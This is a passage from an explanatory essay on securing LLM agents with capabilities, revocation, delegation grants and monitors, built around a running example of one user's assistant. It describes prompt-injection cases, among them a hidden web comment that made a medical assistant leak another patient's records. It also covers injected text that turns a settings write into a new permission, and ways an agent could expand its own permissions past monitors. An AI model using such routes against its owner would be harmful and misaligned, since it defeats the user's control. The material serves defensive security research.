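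Even an ordinary question breaks this condition. Under Miller's rules an answer is also a message, so Ana has to give the assistant a reference for sending it. This reference leads to Ana, who has a reference to the settings. A useful assistant will therefore usually have some path to the settings, and its power depends on what the objects along that path do with its messages. If the object that receives its answers accepts only text and displays it on a screen, the assistant can't use that object to edit anything.

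The proof also requires a platform that enforces the rules. The programming language C++ breaks them by letting a program turn a number into a reference, and Java does so by making some powerful system classes available by name to any program. Unix programs can open files by name, without being given a reference by whoever started them. If Ana's assistant has an unrestricted command-line tool that runs under her account, it effectively holds a reference to every file she can open, including the settings. The rules also don't cover covert channels, such as signals that one program sends another by varying how long it takes to respond.

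### A wrapper and an off switch for the settings

Suppose the settings file also records Ana's quiet hours, when the assistant should not disturb her, and she wants the assistant to be able to adjust them. A reference to the whole file would let it change its permissions too. She can instead give it a reference to a wrapper, a small program that holds the reference to the settings and offers only two operations:

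```
makeQuietHours(settings):
    return an object with these operations:
        get():      return settings.read("quiet_hours")
        set(text):  settings.write("quiet_hours", text)
```

The wrapper attenuates Ana's authority. The assistant can send it only `get` and `set`, and neither returns a reference to the settings. Shapiro (2025) points out in *Capabilities in production systems* that not all capability systems have operations for attenuation, but he insists that none may have an operation that increases a capability's authority.

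Ana may also want to withdraw the access later. Nobody can remove a reference from an object that holds it, and some researchers concluded from this that capability systems can't revoke access. Redell had already described a solution in 1974, a forwarder with an off switch:

```
makeRevocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder:  on any message:
                    if enabled, send it to target and return the answer
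                    otherwise, return an error
    switch:     off():  enabled = false
                on():   enabled = true
    return forwarder and switch
```

Ana creates the wrapper, puts a forwarder in front of it and gives the assistant only the forwarder:

```
quiet              = makeQuietHours(settings)
forwarder, switch  = makeRevocable(quiet)
assistant.receive(forwarder)
```

When Ana calls `switch.off()`, the assistant keeps its reference, but it no longer works. The same is true for every subagent and scheduled job the assistant has passed it to, since they all hold references to the same forwarder. An hourly job can't restore the access, because it has no reference to the switch. The assistant can also put a second forwarder in front of the first when it starts a subagent. The subagent's access then ends as soon as either Ana or the assistant turns it off.

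Turning off a simple forwarder doesn't revoke all access if the target hands out references. If `get` returned an object with its own operation for editing the quiet-hours entry, the assistant could keep using that object after Ana had turned the forwarder off. Miller describes a stronger version called a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction and disables all of them together. Even a membrane can't take back plain data that the assistant has already read.

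If the forwarder runs on a different machine and the network fails, Ana's "off" message may never arrive, and the access continues. Miller proposes that the forwarder disable itself when it loses contact with her for longer than a set time.

### How a wrapper can leak power

The quiet-hours wrapper has a serious flaw, even though it never gives the assistant a reference to the settings. Suppose the settings file is plain text with one entry per line, and `settings.write` copies the new value into the file unchanged. The assistant calls `set` with two lines of text, "22:00 to 07:00" and "assistant: may change permissions". The next time the software reads the file, it treats the second line as a new permission.

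An auditor who looked only at permissions would miss this. The assistant has permission to message the forwarder, the forwarder has permission to use the wrapper, and only the wrapper and Ana have permission to write to the settings. But the assistant has authority to change the permissions, because the wrapper changes them on request. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) describe the compiler case in the same terms, with the user having authority but not permission to write to the billing file.

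Miller gives a second example of the same blind spot, a proposal by two researchers to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use an object. The list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder, so the officer would learn less as people more carefully restricted the access they hand out.

Miller therefore compares two cautious estimates of a program's authority. The first uses only the graph of references and assumes that every object passes on everything it can. The second also takes into account the code of a few objects whose behaviour the analyst understands. Let EA be everything the assistant will eventually be able to bring about, BA the estimate that uses behaviour, and TA the estimate from the graph alone. Then:

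EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Nobody can calculate eventual authority (EA) in general, but if "the assistant changes the permissions" is not in the behavioral bound (BA), it isn't in EA either. The topological bound (TA) includes that change for any wrapper around the settings, because the wrapper could give the assistant its reference to them. Ana can rule out the change only by examining the wrapper's code.

This wrapper would fail the examination until someone fixed `set`. For instance, `set` could accept two numbers between 0 and 23 and write the line itself. The code would still be only a few lines long, and someone could check it completely. Nobody can check a language model this way, so a sound argument about Ana's settings has to rely on the wrapper's behaviour and assume that the assistant might do anything.

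Wrappers that accept file names are harder to get right. Karp's *String processing errors* (2026) relays the example of a tool that should open only files in the folder `/data`. A language model supplies the name `/data/../etc/passwd`. The name begins with `/data`, so it passes a simple text check, but the operating system interprets the two dots as "go up one level" and opens the system's password file. A tool that takes a reference to an already opened file avoids this error because it doesn't have to interpret a name.

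### Boebert's attack on confinement

Confinement means keeping a program from passing information or access to anyone outside a chosen boundary. A basic military secrecy rule lets people read only material at or below their own clearance and write only material at or above it, so secrets can't flow downwards. In 1984 Boebert argued that a pure capability system couldn't enforce this rule, and later researchers took the argument as proof that capabilities can't confine programs at all.

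As Miller and colleagues retell the argument, Alice has low clearance, Bob has high clearance, and each level has a block of memory. Alice may read and write the low block and may write to the high one. Bob may read both but write only to the high one. Alice stores her capability for writing to the low block in the low block. Bob reads it and uses it to copy secrets into the low block, where Alice can read them.

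They accept that the attack works against the system Boebert described. But the attack assumes that anyone who can pass data can also pass capabilities, and nearly all capability systems control the two separately. Such a system can give Bob the right to read data from the low block without the right to read capabilities from it. If nobody at one level has the right to transfer capabilities to or from the other, no capability can cross between them. Alice can still store her capability in the low block, but Bob can't read it from there. Shapiro and Weber later proved formally that the operating system EROS could enforce confinement in this way.

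Another group of critics, writing about Java, objected that any two programs that can exchange references can share their powers without the system's involvement. That is true, and the remedy is to deny the programs any channel that carries references. Miller builds a one-way channel that accepts only whole numbers, so one program can send information to another without giving it any access. Ana could connect her assistant to a subagent through a text-only channel. The assistant then couldn't pass on its access to her mail, though it could still copy her messages into the text.

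Miller also explains how to confine a program from a supplier one doesn't trust. He compares it to buying a pocket calculator in a sealed box. The buyer can't inspect the circuits but can see that no wires come out. In software, the supplier provides the code and the buyer provides all the references, so the program starts with only the connections the buyer chose. A language model on the provider's servers is different because Ana can't see what else those servers are connected to, so she can't confine the information she sends there. But if her own software holds the references and carries out every action, the provider's servers can't use the references directly.

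Boebert's argument does hold when a capability is just a string of characters, like a password or a secret web link, because anyone who can send text can send the capability. Miller concedes that neither capabilities nor any other method can prevent the attack between machines that don't trust each other, where the network carries only bits. This matters for agents because a language model can repeat any secret that appears in its input. Dennis and Van Horn's old design suggests a way around this on one machine. The software keeps the capabilities themselves in a protected list, and the language model writes only the name of the tool it wants to use, so emailing that name to someone gives them no access to the tool.

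### Attacks that capabilities don't stop

Boebert's critics responded by showing that the system in his example was badly designed. A later challenge applies even to well-designed capability systems. In *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks, and found attacks that capabilities do not prevent.

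Their definition concerns a set of memory locations that an attacker wants to overwrite. A program is safe if at least one of these conditions holds for every such location:

1. The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker runs.
2. The attacker could have written the final value there directly, without a deputy.

Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, because the attacker can't obtain a reference to the billing file and so can't pass one on. But Rajani and colleagues give three short programs in which the deputy already has the reference it needs and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it:

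- The deputy copies a value from a location that the attacker can write into a protected one. If the attacker writes 42, the protected location ends up containing 42. They compare this to tricking a web server into sending harmful commands to its database.
- The deputy writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls.
- A location that the attacker can write already contains a reference to a protected location when the program starts. The deputy follows that reference and writes a value that the attacker chose.

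The faulty quiet-hours wrapper allows an attack of the first type. The assistant never names the permission entry or gets a reference to it, but its text ends up in it. An administration program that granted a permission whenever Ana's inbox contained the word "approved" would be vulnerable to the second type, since anyone can send her an email.

Rajani and colleagues also proved that capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a location that needs protection. They admit that this condition makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes, since the deputy could then never write to anything worth protecting. The definition therefore allows a programmer to mark parts of a program as exceptions. Tymshare's compiler would need an exception if it wrote the bills, because customers legitimately influence their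 bills by choosing what to compile.

The disagreement is partly about how to define a confused deputy. In *Confused deputy* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Karp asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out the problem. He defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that someone else designated, so copying the number 42 doesn't count. In the same discussion, Mark Miller said that the argument he made with Yee and Shapiro in 2003 covers deputies that use only capabilities to designate things. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies don't satisfy, though he thinks most of them are safe anyway.

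Ana has no reason to care which definition is right. If text from the assistant becomes a permission in her settings file, she has lost control, no matter who designated the file. For an owner's purposes, then, Rajani and colleagues are right that capabilities alone are not enough, and each program that can write to the settings must be examined separately.

They propose tracking where values come from. Every value carries a label for the least trusted source that influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. If the labels also cover the conditions that decide which commands run, the scheme stops every confused-deputy attack in their small language. But it also stops some harmless programs, including one in which no attacker takes part.

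### When the deputy is a language model

An agent usually has a list of tools, and its language model picks one by writing the tool's name and some parameters. In the 2026 discussion, William Leslie described almost the same arrangement as a way to create a confused deputy in a capability system. The deputy puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. For an agent, the client may be anyone whose text it reads. A stranger who emails Ana has no access to her files, but the email can name a file, and the assistant can use its own access to change that file. The stranger supplies the name and Ana supplies the permission, just as a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file and the staff gave the compiler its licence.

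The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately weak medical assistant to demonstrate this. Its language model could call a tool that took a patient's number and returned that patient's history. The testers logged in as patient 1, asked for another patient's history and got it. They then added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when they gave the assistant a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's history, it fetched and printed the data. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often newer models would obey such a comment.

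Quarkslab fixed the tool without changing the language model. One version of the fix compares the requested number with the logged-in user's identity. A shorter version removes the parameter, so the tool always fetches the logged-in user's record. This turns access to the whole database into something close to a capability for a single record. The hidden comment can still influence the language model, but no tool call can request patient 2's record.

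Ana can apply the same idea to her assistant. Suppose she replaces its access to her home folder with access to one project folder, repairs the quiet-hours wrapper and gives the assistant four references. Even if a stranger's email completely determined what the language model wrote, these would be the limits:

| The assistant holds a reference to | The most an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
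| A reader for Ana's mail | Make the assistant read every message |
| A project folder | Change or delete every file in it |
| The quiet-hours wrapper | Set any valid quiet hours |
| A text channel to Ana | Show her false or misleading text |

None of these gives the attacker control of the permissions, however poorly the language model resists manipulation. As Bucci and colleagues put it, missing permissions keep an AI from doing something bad "even if it tries". The same limits apply to any subagent, because the assistant can give it only the references on this list and references to things the assistant can create or reach through them. If Ana handed out all four through forwarders, she can still turn them off.

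Capabilities don't make the assistant choose well within its limits. It may delete the project files because of an instruction in an email. It may also combine references in ways that Ana didn't foresee. If she adds a tool for sending mail, a stranger's email can make the assistant read her private messages with one tool and send them out with another. Each tool works as intended, and a wrapper around only one of them wouldn't detect anything wrong.

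For the same reason, Ana should never put a reference to the permission settings in the assistant's list, even for a rare and legitimate task. Hardy's compiler could keep its two references apart because a programmer decided in advance which one to use for statistics and which for debugging. A language model chooses which reference to use each time, after reading text from many sources, and the capability rules don't tie a reference to the purpose for which Ana granted it.

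Ana could try to restore the tie by starting a separate subagent for each incoming email, with access only to that email. The subagent couldn't misuse her files. But if it sends the assistant a summary, the stranger's words may influence the assistant through that summary, much as the attacker's 42 reached the protected location. Labels on the data could record this influence. However, nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's output depend on which parts of its input, so a cautious system would have to label everything the assistant did after reading the summary as influenced by the stranger. The system would then refuse many of the tasks Ana wanted an assistant for.

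The assistant can also still send text to Ana. An assistant often needs something its owner didn't foresee. Bucci and colleagues describe how owners who get repeated requests of this kind start to click "OK" without much thought and eventually grant broad access to stop the interruptions. Under the capability rules, each approval is an introduction, and an introduction to the settings would end the guarantee. The program that handles the assistant's requests should therefore have no reference to the settings.

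## Definitions and theorems for language-model agents

Ana's assistant now holds four references: to her mail, a project folder, the quiet-hours wrapper and a text channel to her. It can't reach her permission settings, but a stranger's email can still make it delete her project files. Whether this is privilege escalation, the usual term for a program getting more power than it should have, depends on the definition. Researchers proposed at least three in 2026:

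- Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action that the user's task doesn't need. They call their system SEAgent.
- Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, count any authority that doesn't come from a user's grant by narrowing. *Bounded Agents* takes a similar approach with a system called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC).
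- Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, count any action that someone influenced without having permission to take it.

A single request shows how they differ. Ana writes, "Set my quiet hours to the times in Ben's email." Ben is a colleague with no permission to change anything of hers.

### Actions that the task doesn't need

In the formal model that Ji and colleagues use, a user's query starts a round of steps. At each step, agents receive new information and produce invocations, which are either tool calls with arguments or messages to other agents. The round ends when no agent produces another invocation. Every query q has a minimal set T_q of invocations that are necessary to carry it out. An agent escalates its privileges if it produces an invocation τ outside this set:

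τ ∉ T_q

For Ana's request, T_q contains two tool calls, one that reads Ben's email and one that sets the quiet hours to his times. Any other call is an escalation, even if Ana's settings permit it. Setting the wrong hours is also an escalation, because the arguments are part of the invocation.

This is close to what an owner wants, but no program can look up T_q. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined" and accept that it is often unknown in advance. In this example, T_q depends on times that the assistant learns only by reading the email. T_q also may not be unique, since the assistant could find the email by searching for Ben's name or for a subject line.

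SEAgent therefore enforces something simpler, a set of rules about how information flows. It labels every tool by traits such as how much harm it can do and whether its output may contain unfiltered text. During a round, it builds a graph of how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases. The rules block certain paths through the graph, such as one from unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes sensitive changes. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule.

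Ji and colleagues don't prove that their rules block every action outside T_q, and in general the rules don't. For example, none of the published rules applies if the assistant deletes a project file without having read anything from outside. Ji and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that an agent working alone is trustworthy, although third-party agents in a larger system may have malicious instructions.

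The SEAgent paper argues formally that the system's memory adds no new way to attack it. SEAgent clears an agent's context after each round, and a separate language model picks stored entries to bring back. That model can't rewrite the entries, and each one keeps a record of its source, so an old malicious email produces the same kind of path in the graph as a new one.

They also argue that users can't interfere with one another, because each user has a separate context, graph and memory. This assumes that tool responses depend only on a user's own context and memory, but in their own smart-home example, the owner's assistant uses a tool to read a message left by a guest.

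### Authority that no user granted

In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called the adapter turns a user's authorization into a root grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

| Part | Meaning | Example for Ana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| h | Holder | The assistant |
| p | Purpose | `help` |
| L | Labels of the data it may move | Mail, project |
| O | Operations | Read, write, delegate |
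| S | Sinks, meaning destinations for data | Project folder, quiet hours, Ana's screen |
| d | Remaining levels of delegation | 2 |
| r | Whether someone has revoked the grant | No |

A monitor outside the language model checks every action. It allows an action only if the agent holds the grant it uses and that grant includes the operation, the sink and all the data's labels. The action's purpose must also be the granted one or fall under it, as `help/mail` falls under `help`. Revoking a grant also disables every grant below it, so if Ana revokes her assistant's grant, an hourly job that the assistant started under it stops working.

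An agent can create a child grant c from its own grant g only if all of these conditions hold:

```
purpose(c) is purpose(g) or falls under it
L(c) ⊆ L(g)
O(c) ⊆ O(g)
S(c) ⊆ S(g)
d(c) < d(g)
```

The guarantee is that whenever the monitor allows an action that moves data, an unbroken chain of active grants leads from a user's root grant to the grant the agent used. Each grant in the chain narrows the one before it, and the last one permits the action.

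The proof is by induction on the monitor's log. Only the adapter creates root grants, so every chain starts with a user. The monitor creates a child only after checking the conditions above, and revocation can only disable grants. Before each action, the monitor checks the last grant and confirms that the whole chain is active. The monitor therefore never allows an action that lacks a valid chain.

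Tran-Truong and colleagues allow the attacker to plant text in tool results, shared memory and messages between agents. They assume that the attacker can't bypass the monitor, forge a grant or alter the monitor's records. Labels must also stay attached to data when agents transform it. The adapter must issue the right root grant, because the monitor will enforce a grant even if it is too broad.

APC replaces the grant with a scope, S = (R, A, D, X). The first three parts are the permitted resources, action types and data classifications. X lists combinations of action types that the agent may not use together. An operation called the meet combines two scopes:

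S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions survive only if both scopes contain them, while prohibitions from either scope survive. At each step of a chain p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, where p₀ is the human, software outside the agent computes the next scope:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Suppose Ana's assistant may use her mail and project folder, and it starts a subagent whose role covers mail and a calendar. The subagent gets only the mail. APC drops the calendar automatically, whereas DelegateGuard would reject a request for both mail and calendar.

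APC also gives every chain a budget, which includes a ceiling on total damage. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1 for the harm its misuse could do. The resources still within reach of principal pᵢ are those in its scope whose scores fit its remaining budget:

BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − spent(pᵢ)}

*Bounded Agents* proves that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁) for every link. The meet never adds a resource. The child's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and the child inherits whatever its parent has already spent, so its remaining budget can't be larger. Both sets in the formula therefore stay the same or shrink at each link, and induction extends the containment to the whole chain. The proof requires consistent scores and correct accounting of what each principal has spent. The threat model also assumes that an attacker may fully control one agent or tool server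 but can't compromise the policy software or forge its signatures.

This theorem doesn't by itself protect the permission settings, because the chain starts with Ana, whose scope includes them. The theorem would still be true if every agent in the chain had all her powers. The settings are safe only if the assistant's role, or the root grant in DelegateGuard, leaves them out. Narrowing is still useful, because Ana can check one role or grant instead of every subagent the assistant might start.

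### Harmless actions that combine into a harmful one

An assistant that may both read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents. A monitor that checks each action separately would not prevent this, because the read and the email are each permitted. It would have to take the earlier read into account to refuse the email.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. An agent can get f if and only if it has both u₁ and u₂. An agent with only u₁ is safe, as is one with only u₂, but together they can get f. Two subagents can therefore be dangerous as a pair even if each passes every test on its own. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

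APC records which action types a session has already used, including those used by subagents, and refuses any action that would complete a pair in X. If X contains the pair "read confidential" and "send outside", the assistant can do either one but not both in the same session.

The theorem about this rule states that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome. Suppose one did. It would have to contain both actions of some pair in X. When the later action came up, the earlier one was already in the history, so the monitor would have refused it, which is a contradiction. The proof relies on three assumptions:

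- Every prohibited outcome requires a particular pair of action types, and X contains at least one such pair for each outcome.
- The monitor handles actions one at a time. Otherwise, two subagents could each pass the check before the history showed what the other had done.
- X stays the same throughout the session.

The assumption about required pairs depends on how the tools are sorted into types. If sending email and posting to a website are different types, an attacker can use either one to steal a document, so neither is required. Treating both as "send outside" solves this, but mistakenly putting an export tool under "write" would reopen the gap.

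Some attacks contain no prohibited pair. For example, an agent could read a confidential document, write its contents to another file and then send them in an internal message. APC can also prohibit ordered sequences of three or more action types, even when other actions come between them. The proof is almost the same, since the monitor blocks the action that would complete the sequence.

A user's task can also require a prohibited pair, as when Ana wants the assistant to email Ben a summary of a confidential document. A task description fixed before the session can lift the prohibition on that pair. The theorem then covers only outcomes that the remaining prohibitions prevent, so it no longer rules out sending a different document to a stranger. APC also doesn't keep its history between sessions, so an attacker can read in one session and send in the next.

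Similar combinations could let the assistant change the permission settings. If it could move any of Ana's files and write in the project folder, it could move the settings there and then edit them. Prohibiting "move" together with "write" would prevent this but would also stop a lot of ordinary work. It would be better to block both actions on the settings file.

Making X complete is difficult because there can be a very large number of minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of capabilities that can reach something forbidden but would become safe if any one member were removed. If an attack has twenty steps and either of two tools can perform each one, more than a million different sets of tools are enough to carry it out. Spera gives a different reason, stating that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that every known algorithm may need exponential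 time. But Spera's own fast algorithm for finding everything a set can reach can decide this if it is run once on the whole set and once more with each member left out.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing pairs by attaching the limits to the data. Every value carries the set of destinations it may reach. When a tool combines several values, the result may go only to destinations permitted for all of them. A summary of a confidential document then can't go to an external address, even if the assistant may read documents and send email. The paper's claims cover only data movements that its software can detect and tools with trustworthy descriptions. The rule wouldn't catch a case where a document only influenced which of two messages the assistant sent.

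### Actions that someone behind them couldn't take

Conflux defines privilege escalation by who influenced an action. Let P(u, a) mean that principal u has permission for action a when a takes effect, and let I(e, a) be the set of principals whose input influenced a during run e. The action escalates privilege if at least one member of I(e, a) lacks permission for it.

Nobody can observe exactly which inputs influenced a language model's choice, so the monitor uses a cautious substitute called the decision context:

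DC(e, a) = PC(e) ∪ Prov(a)

PC(e) contains every principal who wrote something that has entered the run, and Prov(a) contains the sources of the arguments that determine what the action affects. The monitor permits the action only if the decision context is known, isn't empty and contains only principals permitted to take it. Reading more can never expand what the assistant may do. For example, once it has read Ben's email, its decision context contains both Ana and Ben, so it can do only what both of them may do.

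Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compare this with a rule that Biba described in 1977, under which a program's trust level drops when it reads less trustworthy data. Conflux keeps the names instead of a single trust level, so Ben can be trustworthy for one action and not for another, and an organization can use the permission table it already has.

Their theorem is that no action escalates privilege if five assumptions hold:

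| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every action with an outside effect passes through the monitor | A tool has its own network connection |
| The records name everyone who influenced the model or the action | An attacker's mail gateway delivers one genuine message and withholds another |
| The software applies the permission rule correctly | The code has a bug |
| The monitor rechecks the exact action as it takes effect | Ana revokes a permission just after the check |
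| The decision context is known and not empty | A document has no recorded author, in which case the monitor refuses |

The second assumption also requires every copy to keep a record of who wrote its sources. If Ana pastes a stranger's text into a note and the system records only her as the author, the decision context will omit the stranger. The withheld message is harder to deal with because the gateway's owner wrote none of the text that the assistant reads, but influenced the assistant's choice by deciding what it would see.

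The proof is again by induction on the events in a run. Reading a document adds its authors to the records, and copying can't remove anyone, so the records always include everyone who has contributed. A call to the language model produces a proposal but grants no permission. Just before an action takes effect, the monitor confirms that everyone in the decision context may take it. The context includes everyone who influenced the action, so they all had permission.

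The theorem does not cover messages or delegation at run time. Conflux rejects delegation operations while it is running, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have examined their delegation rules only in small formal models. The theorem also does not show that an action's arguments are safe. Someone with permission to send money can send any amount unless a separate check blocks it.

The rule can be very restrictive, but changing the order of actions sometimes helps. If Ana wants a file deleted and Ben's email summarized, the assistant can delete the file before it opens the email. If it opened the email first, Ben's lack of permission would block the deletion. No order works for the quiet hours, because setting them uses Ben's times. Ana's consent can't override the rule either, so she would have to type in the times herself or give Ben permission to change her quiet hours.

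### One request and five possible actions

Suppose Ana has just asked for the quiet hours in Ben's email, and the assistant's grant covers the four references it already holds. The table lists the verdict on each of five actions the assistant might take.

| What the assistant does | SEAgent's definition | Narrowing (DelegateGuard, APC) | Conflux's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the quiet hours to Ben's times | allowed | allowed | escalation |
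| Deletes a project file because the email tells it to | escalation | allowed | escalation |
| Deletes a project file before reading the email | escalation | allowed | allowed |
| Starts a necessary subagent, but with all of Ana's permissions | allowed | escalation | allowed |
| Gives itself a new permission before reading the email | escalation | escalation | allowed |

Ana would want only the first action. SEAgent's definition comes closest to matching this, missing only the subagent's excess permissions, but software can't apply it directly. Narrowing allows both deletions because the grant covers the whole project folder. If the grant covered only this task, it would exclude the folder, and both deletions would count as escalations. APC can also compare actions with a task description, which could have the same effect.

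The subagent's permissions don't affect what counts as an escalation under SEAgent's definition, because the formal model can't represent them. Under Conflux's definition, the subagent's excess power isn't an escalation either, because only Ana has influenced the assistant so far and she is allowed to start subagents with any permissions.

The last row matters most for an owner. The definition protects Ana from other people's influence but not from an assistant that goes wrong by itself. In an example from Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, a request from one user produces a decision context that contains only that user, not the agent. If the assistant misunderstands Ana, or decides without outside influence to expand its own permissions, the context still contains only Ana. She is allowed to change the settings, so the action passes.

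She could close this gap by adding the assistant to every decision context as a principal with its own permissions. The monitor would then block a change to the settings, no matter who had influenced it, because the assistant doesn't have permission to make that change.

### Two things a monitor can't work out

Another way to protect Ana is to train a language model to recognize malicious instructions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue that no such defence can be enough. Their argument covers any deterministic defence that uses only the user's request and what the language model sees or produces.

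Suppose the model reads exactly the same text in two runs, but Ben wrote it in one and a stranger wrote it in the other. The text leads to an action that Ben has permission for and the stranger doesn't. The defence receives identical information in both runs, so it must either permit the action both times, which is wrong for the stranger, or refuse it both times, which is wrong for Ben.

Their argument shows that a defence of this kind must sometimes permit an unauthorized action or refuse an authorized one. They state the conclusion too strongly, as a proof that such a defence can't guarantee that no unauthorized action gets through. A defence that refuses everything does guarantee this, as they point out. Reliable records of who wrote the text would distinguish the two runs, but those records have to come from outside the model. They also aren't enough for a useful agent. If Ana may both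 archive and delete a file, the records don't show which she wants, so the language model still has to choose.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on any monitor that checks the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants but ignores the content and amount of data. If such a monitor permits an agent to post a harmless comment on a public website, it also permits the agent to post a secret there when everything else is the same, because it can't detect the difference. Anyone who visits the site can then read the secret.

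Their proposition is that arbitrary secrets can leak this way, but the proof only works if the secret has the same labels as the harmless comment. If a reliable label marks a document as confidential and the grant doesn't cover confidential data, the monitor will block the message. The leak is unavoidable if the data carries a permitted label or if the agent can declare that its own message contains nothing sensitive.

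The same argument applies to the faulty quiet-hours wrapper. A monitor that ignores content can't distinguish a valid time from text that adds a permission, so narrowing the grants can't prevent the added permission without also blocking the write. Something has to check the text, as the repaired wrapper does.

### Changes to the permissions themselves

The proofs for DelegateGuard, APC and Conflux assume that an attacker can't tamper with the software or records that determine what is permitted. Ana can't assume this about her assistant, because it is what she wants to establish. Each definition needs an addition to cover changes to the permission table.

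SEAgent's formal state contains the agents' contexts, invocations and responses, but no permissions. A change of permissions can appear only as a tool call. Ji and colleagues give an example in which a homeowner asks an assistant to let their daughter in, using the identity number from a recent message. An attacker adds text to the message to substitute another number. Ji and colleagues tried this attack on CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of tool calls before reading any untrusted text. CaMeL made the right calls in the right order but gave the attacker access to the front door.

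This is an escalation by SEAgent's definition, because the call contained the wrong number. But a rule that stops unfiltered messages from influencing the door tool would also block the honest request. SEAgent can ask the user about such cases, and the user can answer "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent rule to SEAgent's policy. The definition covers agents' invocations but not this change by the user. An owner would need to treat every new rule as a change of permissions and keep agents from prompting it.

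DelegateGuard covers more, since its guarantee includes every grant that one agent passes to another, but it doesn't cover how the adapter issues root grants. If an agent could get the adapter to issue a new root grant, the agent would gain power through a valid chain. The adapter already requires a user's confirmation or an organizational rule before it adds an external sink. To protect owner-level control, it should also never issue a grant over the permission settings at an agent's request.

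In APC, the scope is signed at the start of a session and can only narrow during it. But an assistant could edit the file that sets the next session's scope without breaking any rule in the current session. The scope settings therefore must be outside every agent's scope, and a proof must cover all sessions together.

Conflux checks permissions as each action happens, so an earlier change to permissions can affect whether a later action is allowed. Suppose granting permissions were an ordinary action. Before reading any email, the assistant could grant Ben permission to delete project files, since only Ana has influenced it and she may grant that permission. It could then read Ben's email and delete the file he names, which Ana and Ben may now both do. Neither step counts as an escalation under the definition, but Ben has gained a power that Ana never decided to give him. The actual system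 prevents this only by refusing all delegation at run time. Adding the assistant to the decision context would also prevent it, provided the assistant has no permission to grant anything.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks policy changes directly. A language model proposes rules about which tool calls the agent may make and updates them as the task develops. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old rules allowed, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. A deceived language model therefore can't expand the agent's permissions by itself, unless someone has set the system to approve every expansion automatically.

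Ana can safely apply this test to the assistant's row of her permission table but not to her own, because removing her right to change the settings would also count as narrowing. Nothing the assistant does or starts may add a right over the settings to any agent's row or remove one from hers. The monitor must enforce this for every command that changes the table, and no tool may write to where the table is stored. Under those conditions, the induction that protected "own" in the file example also works for Ana's settings.

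## Delegation chains written into tokens

DelegateGuard's monitor can check a chain of grants because it keeps a record of every grant. Another company's service has no access to those records, so the request has to include evidence of the grants. This evidence is usually a token, a piece of data that shows what its holder may do.

Suppose Ana's employer stores project files in an online archive. The archive has a contract with the employer but has never dealt with Ana. Her assistant starts a subagent to read one file, `budget.txt`, from her project folder in the archive. Before sending the file, the archive has to verify that the request traces back to a permission Ana granted and stays within every limit that anyone added later in the chain.

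### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the protocol behind most screens that ask whether an app may use someone's account. An authorization server issues tokens, and services accept them in place of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another.

The subagent sends the employer's authorization server two tokens, one that represents Ana and one that represents itself. If the server agrees, it returns a new token for the archive, which might contain these lines:

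```
"aud":   "https://archive.example"
"sub":   "ana"
"scope": "files.read"
"act":   { "sub": "subagent",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
```

The "sub" line names the person whose rights are in use. The outer "act" names the program now acting for her, and the inner one names the program that acted before it. A related entry, "may_act", identifies who may act for the subject, and the server can check it before approving an exchange. Both "act" and "may_act" only identify programs or people, so expiry times and other limits have no meaning inside them.

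The archive can check the server's signature without knowing Ana. But the token contains only the latest scope, so the archive can't compare it with the scope the assistant had. It has to trust the server to have narrowed the scope at each hop, and the standard leaves narrowing to the server's policy. In one of the standard's own examples, the new token has the same three scopes as the old one and expires about 50 minutes later.

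The names in a token are also of limited use, because the standard requires a service to base its decision on the main entries and the current actor and to ignore earlier actors. Suppose the assistant persuades Ana's scheduler to exchange a token for one that can change her permission settings. The new token lists the scheduler as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. The settings service can't use the assistant's involvement as a reason to refuse the request, so the confused deputy attack succeeds unless the authorization server refuses the exchange.

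Jones and colleagues also allow impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana. Impersonation is the direct route to owner-level control because the service can't distinguish the assistant from her. To protect the owner, an authorization server should never issue an agent such a token for the permission settings.

### Macaroons

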